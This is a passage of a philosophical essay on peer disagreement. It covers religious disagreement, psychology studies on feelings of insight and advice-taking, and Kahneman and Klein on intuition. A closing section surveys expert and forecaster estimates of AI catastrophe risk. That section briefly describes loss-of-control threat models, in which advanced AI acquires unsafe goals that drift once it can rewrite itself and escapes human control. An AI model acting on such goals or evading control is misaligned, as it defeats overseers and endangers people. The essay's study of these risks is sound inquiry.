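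This is a good reason to continue a practice but a weak reason to be confident in what it teaches. King imagines six patients who all feel fine until a doctor announces that five of them will soon die of a disease. He says each should be at least a little worried. Surely each should be very worried, since a patient who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the others has a five in six chance of dying. If six religions with conflicting doctrines are equally well established, at least five have false doctrines, and the lack of a test to identify them doesn't improve any believer's chances of being right. A religion's good effects don't set it apart either, if the philosopher John Hick is right that all the major religions turn people away from self-centredness.

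A believer may have practical reasons to keep her commitment. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, argues that even if evidence alone calls for suspending judgement, it doesn't follow that people should suspend it. Taking part in a valuable religious way of life tends to produce belief, and a person could hardly take part wholeheartedly while guarding against belief. These practical reasons may justify her commitment, but they don't make the doctrines more probable.

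### Plantinga's defence of exclusive belief

A religious exclusivist believes that the central claims of her religion are true and that anything incompatible with them is false. In *Pluralism: A Defense of Religious Exclusivism* (1995), Plantinga defended exclusivists who know about the piety of people in other religions and have no argument that would convince most of them. Critics call such exclusivists arrogant or arbitrary. Plantinga replied that the critics are in the same position, because they also hold a view that many thoughtful people reject and can't be argued into.

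Plantinga also denied that a believer who stands firm is being arbitrary. Treating equally good views differently would be arbitrary, but she doesn't think the views are equally good. She thinks the others have made a mistake, have a blind spot, or haven't received a grace that she has. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he added that if Christianity is true, God has probably given people a way of knowing it, so critics can't show that Christians lack knowledge without first showing that Christianity is false.

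Plantinga is right that suspending judgement is no safer from controversy than believing. But a Muslim can also say that others have a blind spot and that God would have given people a way to know the truth. Plantinga's argument shows that believers have knowledge if their religion is true and they came to believe it in the right way, but they can't use it to find out which religion is true.

Plantinga is more persuasive in a case about a stolen letter. A professor is the suspect because he had a motive and an opportunity, and a reliable colleague claims to have seen him slip into the office. But he clearly remembers spending the whole afternoon walking alone in the woods. He may keep believing he is innocent even though he can't convince anyone. He has good private evidence, and he can explain why it is better than his colleague's without relying on his innocence. People mistake someone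 they glimpse in a doorway far more often than they misremember a whole afternoon. An exclusivist would need a similar reason to think that other people's religious experiences mislead more often than hers, and Plantinga doesn't give her one.

### Rival experiences

The symmetry objection is strongest when both sides have had religious experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Buddhist whose experiences in meditation convince him that there is no self, and a Muslim whose mystical experiences support her faith. Feldman's reasoning about the theist and the atheist also applies to them. If both are equally convinced and equally trustworthy, neither has a reason to favour their own experience.

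The encyclopedia also offers a reply. People describe their experiences in crude terms such as "incredibly profound", so two people may use the same words for very different experiences. A believer who has had an astonishingly intense experience can easily imagine people using the same words about something weaker, but he can hardly imagine anything stronger. He may then reasonably think that his experience was probably better evidence than theirs.

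Vague descriptions are a good reason to be unsure how two experiences compare, but they don't give a mystic the advantage over an equal who disagrees. People find it hard to imagine an experience more intense than the most intense one they have had, so if a thousand mystics each compared their strongest experience with what they could imagine, nearly all would place it near the top. Unlike a detective with many past cases, a mystic may have had only one such experience, and nobody has told her whether it was accurate.

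The conflict may also be smaller than it appears. James thought that the mystical feeling has no doctrine of its own and can be combined with many philosophies. Hick goes further and suggests that people in all the great religions encounter the same transcendent reality, which he calls "the Real", and interpret it through the ideas of their culture. On that view, the Buddhist and the Muslim might keep the belief that they have met something beyond the ordinary world but become less confident in their doctrines. Their agreement gives some support to that more modest claim, but people could also report similar states because human brains are alike and respond to meditation and prayer in similar ways.

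### Having no experience at all

Many sceptics have never sensed God's presence, but they have had no rival experience either. Not having an experience can be evidence, but it is usually weaker evidence than having one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that if God exists, 30% of the people who sincerely seek him have a vivid sense of his presence, and that if he doesn't exist, 10% have the same feeling from natural causes. Someone who starts out 50% confident that God exists and has the feeling should rise to 75%. Someone who seeks and doesn't have it should fall only to 44%. If such experiences were ten times rarer in both cases, not having one would be almost no evidence against God's existence.

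The more likely a person thinks God is to answer sincere seekers, the more an unanswered search should lower her confidence that he exists. Suppose God would answer 90% of sincere seekers, and 10% would still have the experience if there were no God. Having the experience would then raise her confidence from 50% to 90%, and lacking it would lower it to 10%. Some philosophers argue similarly that a loving God would make himself known to everyone who was willing, so willing people who don't believe are evidence that there is no such God. A theist can reply that God might hide to avoid forcing anyone into a relationship with him. But if she thinks God seldom answers, she can't also be surprised that he didn't answer the sceptic.

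The number of people on each side also matters. On the 30% and 10% figures, if people's experiences are independent, five people who seek and find nothing slightly outweigh one who finds something. People who never prayed should not be counted, just as someone who never looked out of the window is not a witness to whether the dean was on the quad.

The absence of religious experience is also easier to convey than its presence. A sceptic who says she prayed for a year and felt nothing has told her hearers nearly everything, so she can seldom claim that her evidence is better than they realise. But if, during acute suffering, she felt the silence itself as a sign that nobody was there, that experience is as hard to convey as the believer's sense of peace.

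### Insight and eyesight

John Pittard, in *Disagreement, Deference, and Religious Commitment* (2019), thinks some believers have private evidence that is better than an experience. *Some Reluctant Skepticism about Rational Insight* (Bogardus and Burton 2023) describes and criticises his position. Pittard accepts that two friends should give both views equal weight when they see different horses win by a nose. He says the same when they work out shares of $43 and $45, because the steps are no longer clear in either friend's mind. But he thinks someone with rational insight, who grasps for herself that a claim is true or that an argument for it is good, may give her own side more weight. He therefore rejects Independence, the rule against using disputed reasoning to discount an opponent.

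This helps some believers more than others. A believer who felt God's presence is apparently in the same position as someone who watched the race. A believer who has thought hard about a doctrine and sees why it must be true might have the kind of insight Pittard means.

His main example is Mary, who lives in a world with five incompatible religions. Her insight is genuine and moderately clear, and before she knows what other people believe she is about 80% confident in her own religion. She then learns that either nearly everyone shares her view or opinion is evenly divided among the five. She spreads her confidence as follows:

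| | People agree with Mary | People disagree, and one group has insight | People disagree, and no group has insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her religion is true | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| Her religion is false | 7% | 4% | 8% |

When she discovers that opinion is divided, she drops the first column. The other two add up to 30%, of which 18 points are in her favour, so she should be 60% confident. On the equal weight view, she should be only 20% confident.

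Mary ends so far above 20% because of two assumptions. First, she assumes that some group probably has insight. She thinks this is twice as likely as the alternative, and if she thought it half as likely, she would end at 40%. Second, she assumes that if one group has insight, there is an 80% chance that it is hers. She bases that figure on how clear her insight is, but members of the other groups may find their own insights just as clear. If a hundred people from each religion reasoned like Mary, all five hundred would be 60% confident in their own religion, but at most a hundred would be right.

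Bogardus and Burton ask why moderate insight should count for more than eyesight. On Pittard's own account, a person can misdescribe an insight, mistake its object or be wrong that she is having one. They also ask what it means for good reasoning to be "discernible" to the person who has it. If she only has to be aware of it, then the friend who correctly worked out $43 could favour his own answer, but Pittard denies that he could. If she has to be certain that the insight is genuine, as most people are that five shares can't add up to more than the bill, then Mary doesn't meet the condition. They conclude that only insight of that rare and certain kind can break the symmetry, though they say they would prefer Pittard to be right.

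Pittard's replies to related objections suggest part of an answer. He argues that a person can grasp something directly even if people sometimes wrongly think they have. A neuroscientist might convince someone who sees only blackness that she is seeing bright colours, but it doesn't follow that the rest of us aren't directly aware of our colour experiences. Bogardus and Burton reply that the possibility of error still removes the certainty that would entitle Mary to favour her side.

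They ask for too much there, because a symmetry-breaker doesn't have to be certain. At the restaurant, you may stand firm against $450 while allowing a tiny chance that you have misread the bill. Pittard's best answer is probably that Mary still has her reasons in front of her. She can go through them again during the dispute, show her opponent the step on which they disagree and check whether it still looks sound. That does distinguish her from the friend who got $43.

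It distinguishes her less well from a witness, because two people at a window can also keep looking. Pittard could say that looking gives them only a sign of the truth, while Mary grasps why her view is true. That would be an advantage if she could tell genuine insight from false insight, which also feels like grasping reasons. But her insight is only moderately clear, so she can't tell reliably. She may favour her view to the extent that impressions like hers are right more often than her opponents', and Pittard gives no independent reason to think they are.

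### Whether religious opponents are equals

Some writers think that arguments about disagreement between equals hardly apply to religion. King describes two friends, one training as a Catholic priest and the other as a Buddhist priest, who have carefully explained all their arguments to each other. They still have different experiences, traditions of testimony and intuitions, so their evidence differs. Even if only arguments count as evidence, their experiences affect how they respond to those arguments, so there is no particular reason to think they respond equally well. Holley similarly argues that people who start from different assumptions won't even agree on what the evidence is.

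Believers and sceptics may also disagree about who is a good judge. Many religions value purity of heart, love of God or years of meditation above learning and intelligence, and a believer who accepts such a standard has less reason to defer to a clever sceptic. Lackey objects that a sexist could dismiss women's opinions in the same way. The standard can also favour the other side, since some atheists are as loving as any believer. For meditation, a fairer test would be to ask people who practised for decades and then left the religion. They met the standard, and because they once believed, it is hard to say that they were never open to the truth.

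Graham Oppy, an Australian philosopher of religion, allows that religious opponents can be equals. In *Disagreement*, he points out that equals often have evidence they can't share, as when two experienced doctors draw on years of cases they have mostly forgotten. But he thinks your disagreeing with me about religion gives me no reason to change my mind, even if you are my equal. He says my grounds for thinking that I am right and you are wrong are "just my grounds for believing as I do".

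Oppy supports this with an example of twenty judges who are each right 95% of the time and who each get a different 5% of cases wrong. If each suspended judgement whenever another disagreed, they would never reach a verdict, so he thinks it better to stand firm. He has shown that it is foolish to suspend judgement whenever anyone disagrees. But exactly one judge is wrong in every case, so a judge who changed her mind whenever the other nineteen disagreed with her would always be right, while one who ignored her colleagues would be right only 95% of the time.

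In *Religious Disagreement Is Not Unique*, Turnbull also thinks that unshareable evidence is common outside religion. Her example is a belief in scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true. Such a belief may rest on many small judgements about arguments and counterexamples, which the believer can't share because she has forgotten them. Turnbull concludes that religious disagreement should worry believers less, since it resembles other kinds. The comparison helps believers only as far as people are entitled to stand firm in those other disputes, where their opponents have also forgotten some of their evidence.

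King also gives sceptics an argument that doesn't require the people who disagree to be equals. Most of the world's religious beliefs conflict with many others, so many must be false. The arguments are hard to assess, and able people assess them differently. Each person has only a small part of the relevant evidence. Most people would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere. (Benton also notes in *Disagreement and Religion* that the distribution of religious beliefs suggests how strongly social groups shape what people believe.) Each of these facts should make a believer a little less confident, and together they might require a large reduction in confidence.

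How far a theist's confidence should fall depends on whether her religion would lead her to expect such confusion. In one of King's examples, a theist starts out 90% confident that God exists. If the chance of this much confusion is 50% without God and 5% with God, her confidence should fall to 47%. If the chance is 50% either way, it should stay at 90%. Christianity teaches that sin clouds people's knowledge of God, so King puts the chance of such confusion at 75% if Christianity is true. Even if the confusion were almost certain if Christianity were false, a Christian's confidence would fall only from 90% to 87%.

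Other religions can make the same argument, since Buddhists also teach that delusion hides the truth from most people. Religious confusion therefore does little to favour one of these religions over another. King raises a further difficulty for the Christian, who started at 90% because she took her grounds for belief to be very good. If people are as bad at judging religious matters as her religion teaches, she has to explain why she trusts her own judgement of those grounds.

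## Experiments on whether a feeling of insight tracks the truth

Anyone who stands firm because of an insight assumes that answers that come with a feeling of insight are more likely to be right. Psychologists can test this by giving people questions with known answers, asking which of their answers came with that feeling, and checking whether those answers were correct more often than the rest.

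### Sudden solutions to puzzles

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments in which people solved puzzles under a time limit. One experiment used words, one used pictures, and two used puzzles that combined them. Participants reported whether they had worked out each answer step by step or it had come to them suddenly. In all four experiments, the sudden answers were correct more often. Big Think, a popular science site, reports that 93.7% of sudden answers were correct, compared with 78.3% of step-by-step answers, with 15 seconds for each puzzle. At least one experiment was small, with 38 participants according to Scientific American.

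Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work is finished, whereas someone reasoning step by step can stop early and guess. This fits their finding that participants tended to give a wrong answer when reasoning failed and to run out of time when insight failed. Part of insight's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from the time limit, and someone who has thought about free will for thirty years isn't guessing to meet a deadline.

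*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* found the same pattern with about 430 people and three similar kinds of puzzle. In one kind, remote associates, the solver looks for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for cottage, swiss and cake.

| Puzzle | Right when the answer came by insight | Right when it came by analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates | 63% | 38% |
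| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

Answers that came with a feeling of insight were more accurate each time, but on TriBond 62% of them were still wrong. How far to trust the feeling therefore depends on the task.

These figures do supply a modest symmetry-breaker. Suppose you and I give different answers to a remote associates puzzle and one of us is right. My answer sprang to mind and you worked yours out. If our mistakes are independent, the odds in my favour are 0.634 × 0.624 to 0.376 × 0.366, so I am about 74% likely to be right. Relying on this reason is consistent with Independence, since we could have agreed on it before seeing the puzzle. But if your answer sprang to mind too, my chance of being right is only 50%, and in long philosophical disputes both sides usually have a feeling of insight.

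*Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports three more studies, which also found that aha feelings went with correct answers. It adds that its results can't separate the feeling from the way of solving that tends to produce it. If the accuracy comes from the way of solving, the same feeling produced in some other way may not be evidence that an answer is correct.

### Feelings of insight with the wrong cause

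Researchers can induce feelings of insight about wrong answers. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports two experiments in which people saw material that brought certain words to mind, then tried to solve anagrams that resembled those words but had different solutions. They had many aha moments about wrong solutions. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling is some evidence of accuracy. But a person needs experience of both kinds to know what a weak insight feels like, and on a question like free will nobody has told her which of her insights were false.

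Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that people use the feeling of insight as a shortcut instead of slowly reviewing the evidence. If so, an insight about one thing might make something else seem true. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Laukkonen and colleagues tested this. People judged how likely claims were to be true, such as that lithium is the lightest of metals. Some claims had a key word scrambled, so that "lithium" appeared as "iliuthm". People gave the highest ratings to claims whose anagram they had solved, whether the claims were true or false, even though solving an anagram gives no evidence for the claim. The effect was strongest when solving the anagram gave them an aha moment.

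*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* extends the finding to claims that belong to a person's worldview. It opens with the philosopher Rob Sips's account of how a rapid stream of aha moments during psychosis wrecked his worldview. Of these studies, this one has the subject closest to philosophical disputes. Without an answer key, such a design can't show whether insights make people's worldviews more or less accurate. It can show that the sense of truth responds to something irrelevant, which is a reason to give that sense less weight. It doesn't follow that van Inwagen's conviction about free will has an irrelevant cause, because nudging a rating with an anagram is different from producing a conviction that has survived decades of argument with Lewis.

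McGuinness and colleagues compared insights in fields with and without objectively correct answers, using diaries that 45 physicists and 53 professional writers had kept for two weeks. Each evening, participants reported their most creative idea, noted whether it had felt like an aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The writers initially rated their aha ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but this gap shrank to 0.26 at the second rating. For the physicists it shrank only from 0.82 to 0.65.

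The comparison is rough. People rated their own ideas both times, and the writers were on average about fifteen years older than the physicists. Physicists also face open-ended problems. So McGuinness and colleagues had 100 people do both kinds of task online. The participants solved remote associates puzzles and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, which two independent judges scored. Stronger feelings of insight were correlated with better answers on both tasks. But on the open-ended task, the feelings correlated much more strongly with people's own ratings than with the judges' scores.

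Philosophical questions, unlike a writer's, presumably have right answers. But philosophers, like the writers, have nothing to check an idea against on the day it arrives. The most natural reading for philosophers is that an insight is some evidence that an idea is right, but weaker evidence than it seems at the time.

### Weighing other people's estimates

A second line of research examines how people use an opinion that conflicts with their own. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then revises her own. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and what they would pay for it in a fourth. People discounted advice relative to their own opinion, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. In a working paper quoted in a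 post on Overcoming Bias, Ilan Yaniv puts the typical weights at 70% for one's own opinion and 30% for that of someone equally well qualified.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. This is close to the steadfast thinker's argument for favouring her own insight. In the laboratory, it doesn't justify favouring one's own opinion, because the adviser has reasons too and the answers can be checked for accuracy.

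Giving too little weight to a single adviser loses fairly little accuracy. If two people's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the expected squared error, and a 70/30 split cuts it by 42%. The loss grows with the number of advisers because, as Yaniv (2012) reports, people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. With eight advisers, averaging all nine estimates would remove 89% of the squared error, but giving the eight a combined weight of 30% removes only 50%.

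Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, in *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), come closest to testing private evidence. Their participants saw a jar from one angle and estimated how many objects it held. They then learned an adviser's estimate and the different angle it was made from. Some angles are much better than others. For example, cylinders standing in a jar are easy to count from above. A separate group of 200 people could generally tell which views were better. The 200 participants who had a human adviser gave the advice a weight of 38% or 39% on average. They gave it more weight when the adviser had the better view, but even when they could tell that this was so, they gave it less than would have made their answers most accurate.

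Another 75 participants, who thought the advice came from an AI system although people had produced those estimates too, gave it a weight of 46% to 49%. They could see an AI's reasons no better than a person's, so hidden reasons can't be the whole explanation. Julia Minson, who has also run advice experiments, argued similarly in a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* that people would underweight advice even if they had no better access to their own reasons than to other people's.

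One alternative is that people have learned, or evolved, to be wary of advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting people too much can end very badly. This is a fair defence of the habit, but like the argument from personal information, it does little to justify discounting the view of an opponent one has known for years.

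These experiments show that people favour their own view even when doing so makes them less accurate. They can't show that a philosopher loses accuracy this way, because nobody can score answers about free will for accuracy. But a philosopher who feels that her insight outweighs an equal's should expect to feel that way whether or not it does.

### Looking inward for bias

Christensen and Lackey both rely on the idea that I know my own state of mind better than anyone else's. That is plausible for drunkenness and lying, but Emily Pronin, a psychologist at Princeton, has shown that it is much less so for bias.

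On the Hidden Brain podcast episode *Mind Reading 2.0*, Pronin recalls an early study in which her team described common biases in neutral terms, such as thinking well of attractive people in every respect. Participants immediately recognised the biases in other people but thought they showed them quite a bit less. Because most people can't be less biased than most others, many participants were wrong about themselves. Pronin calls this the bias blind spot.

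Pronin and Kugler's *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) traces part of the bias blind spot to what people count as evidence. Participants gave more weight to introspection than to behavior when they judged their own bias, but not when they judged other people's. But bias tends to work unconsciously, as Pronin points out in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*. If I search my mind for bias and find none, I have learned very little, because I would probably have found none even if I were biased.

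Christensen's friend who overrates her son's violin playing is therefore typical. An opponent who has watched me argue for years may have better evidence about whether I am biased than I have.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves partly because others' judgements differ from their own. Independence often rules out this inference, but if they are right, people make it habitually, and we should expect people in any serious dispute to feel that their opponent must have a blind spot.

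### Judging your own argument as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online and asked them to explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the experimenters told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and argument as the other person's.

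When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of those who hadn't, 56% had rejected their own argument. They judged their arguments better than they had when writing them, since they rejected 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick intuitive answers, then gave arguments for them and could change their answers. The experimenters later presented each person's own argument on one problem as someone else's. On that problem, the people who missed the trick had earlier abandoned 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so the fact that an answer had survived their own scrutiny was no sign that it was right. When they took the argument for someone else's, they accepted 57% of the arguments for right answers and 31% of those for wrong ones. Their acceptance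 therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise a hearer's confidence in an answer from 50% to 65%.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that the analysis leaves out everyone who noticed the trick, and that those people tended to be the better reasoners. The trick also changes two things at once, because participants were defending an answer they wrongly believed they had given. Some may have rejected a good argument out of loyalty to that answer.

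Trouche and colleagues think people examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and accept it with little scrutiny when they agree. Distrust of other people doesn't seem to explain the results. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a later test in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source didn't seem to affect how they judged the arguments.

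The logic problems took minutes and had an answer key, while philosophers have often spent years answering objections. Even so, the experiment is relevant to anyone who says her argument still seems sound each time she goes over it. Whether the argument convinces an able opponent may be a better test of it than her own repeated approval.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Some intuitions are excellent. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, set out to find where they disagreed about intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt the view that a skilled intuition is a kind of recognition: something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. Skill of this kind needs two things:

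- a regular environment, in which there are stable relationships between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next
- a chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback

The nurse with a hunch can meet both conditions. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some of these weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned the cues into a training programme.

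Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection himself.

People can feel sure of intuitions that are unreliable. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he went on feeling just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that nothing in the experience itself separates correct intuitions from faulty ones, so judging an intuition requires looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning it.

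Van Inwagen's sense that his wife is angry does well on both counts. Kahneman and Klein themselves mention noticing that a friend is angry, or hearing tension in a familiar voice, as ordinary cases of recognition. Anger shows in the face and voice, and a husband usually finds out fairly soon whether he was right. He has also had far more practice with this one person than their friends have, which gives him a reason to trust himself over them that doesn't depend on whether she is angry tonight. (The feedback isn't perfect, since asking someone repeatedly whether she is angry can make her so.)

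Mathematicians' hunches also do well, though the feedback is slower. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with genuine expertise that includes mathematicians, chess masters and livestock judges. A proof or a counterexample eventually settles many conjectures. The feeling of insight alone is weaker evidence. *Now I Get It!*, a 2024 experiment, found that 61% of people learning a new mathematical concept reported at least one eureka moment, and presumably most of them had no exceptional mathematical talent. Gödel's unprovable hunch about the number of points on a line does not meet the conditions for intuitive expertise. His record on provable questions is some reason to take the hunch seriously, if the same skill applies.

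Free will fails the second condition and perhaps the first. No philosopher has ever found out whether her intuition about it was right, so she has had no chance to correct a wrong one. Instead, the reactions of teachers and colleagues teach her to have the intuitions they approve of. Long-range political judgement has a similar problem. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which experienced experts forecast distant political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the complexity of the subject, which they think makes it impossible to forecast.

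They also mention that weaker chess players can see that a champion's move is good once someone leads them through it. Few people find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. So a real insight will often convince people who lacked it once they see it worked out. Van Inwagen explained to Lewis everything he could put into words, but Lewis remained unconvinced.

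A philosopher does get quick, clear feedback on some of her work. Colleagues point out an invalid step or produce a counterexample, and she can see that they are right. She may well become very good at telling which arguments are valid. Kahneman and Klein call uneven skill like this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. A financial analyst can be good at judging whether a company will do well and have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. They add that the analyst and the people watching him find it hard to tell where his skill ends.

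## What each side of the AI catastrophe dispute says it can see

As with free will, nobody has had feedback on whether their views about an AI catastrophe are right. People who think advanced AI might cause one mainly fear that companies will build systems far more capable than humans, fail to give them safe goals, and lose control of them. Sceptics think such systems are a long way off or impossible, or that society will have time to deal with the danger. Both sides include people who have worked on AI for decades and know the other side's main arguments.

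### How far apart the estimates are

The broadest figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It released its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey asked how likely it is that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

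Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The question covered extinction and also a permanent loss of power, which people could survive. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he overstates the result by describing the median as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

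Only about one in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and some of the others objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned people to three wordings of the main question, and that the median in 2023 was 5% or 10% for each. So the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, but every version still asks people to estimate the probability of a disaster they might not have brought up themselves.

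When researchers could name any worry, only 3% said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster one day and still worry more about the misinformation she expects this year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions). In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it gives their answers from May and June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays the overall medians, and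 the institute gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Part of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. But speed can't explain the whole gap. When experts assume rapid progress, their median estimate for 2100 rises only from 5% to 10%, while some laboratory researchers put the chance of extinction at 50% or more.

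Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. The superforecasters disagree with the worried side about how often such an event would grow into something thousands or millions of times worse. Some panel members wrote that smaller disasters would push governments to act before a tenth of humanity died.

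Other panels are gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts thought that, if nothing special is done, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. They counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Even so, their figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance to an event that is easier to bring about than the Delphi study's catastrophes. Only about a quarter of that probability falls by 2031, which makes roughly 15% for all such risks together.

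The newest polls are smaller but show the same spread. Cybernews, an online publication, asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 whether a self-improving system could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found this very plausible and 8% not at all plausible. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers university in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%. It also reports that others called the evidence very weak, and that a third group said nobody knows enough to give a figure. The three professors are colleagues, so their answers may not be independent.

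### How little long exchanges have changed

The gap has persisted through a good deal of discussion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and deliberation from June to October, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. At the end, the median superforecaster still put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at about 2%, while the median AI expert put it at 12%. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel put it at 2.4%. They aren't all the same people, but four years of rapid progress in AI seem to have made little difference to the typical superforecaster's estimate.

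The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and published the results in 2024. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent weeks reading, talking and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. By the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved far towards the other. Even the best question they found, which should be answered by 2030, would on average close only about one percentage point of the gap.

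In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 0.12% is about 1 to 830, so the worried group's odds were about 200 times higher. If the two groups had started from the same opinion and differed only in their private evidence, that evidence would have to account for a factor of 200 after they had spent weeks trying to share everything they could.

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted steep falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon a disaster would happen and how total it would be.

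### What the worried side claims

Few of the best-known people in the dispute claim, as van Inwagen did, to have an insight that their opponents lack, though the gap between the two sides has persisted. Even those with the most extreme views mostly give reasons that anyone can read.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) sums up their case. They argue that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, that the goals engineers specify in training won't stay the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans because they grow networks instead of designing them. These are arguments that can be shared, and in 2007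 Yudkowsky himself found it suspicious when people said their reasons couldn't be passed on.

He came closer to claiming something he couldn't share in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it wouldn't make anyone his peer, and that a peer could have written it without prompting. He was claiming a skill that people can't get from reading alone, and this claim sets him apart from many of his supporters as well as his critics. He wasn't claiming that the danger rests on hidden evidence, since anyone can read the list and dispute it.

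Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has also set out his case so that opponents can dispute each step. In a 2021 report, he divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. In a 2023 essay, he wrote about his gut feelings as well. He had long believed that the risk was serious, but he felt it more strongly as he saw better models up close, even though their progress was roughly what he had expected. He doesn't offer this feeling as extra evidence. He thinks that people who can predict that they will be more worried later should be more worried now, so he sees the stronger feeling as a delayed response to an argument he already accepted.

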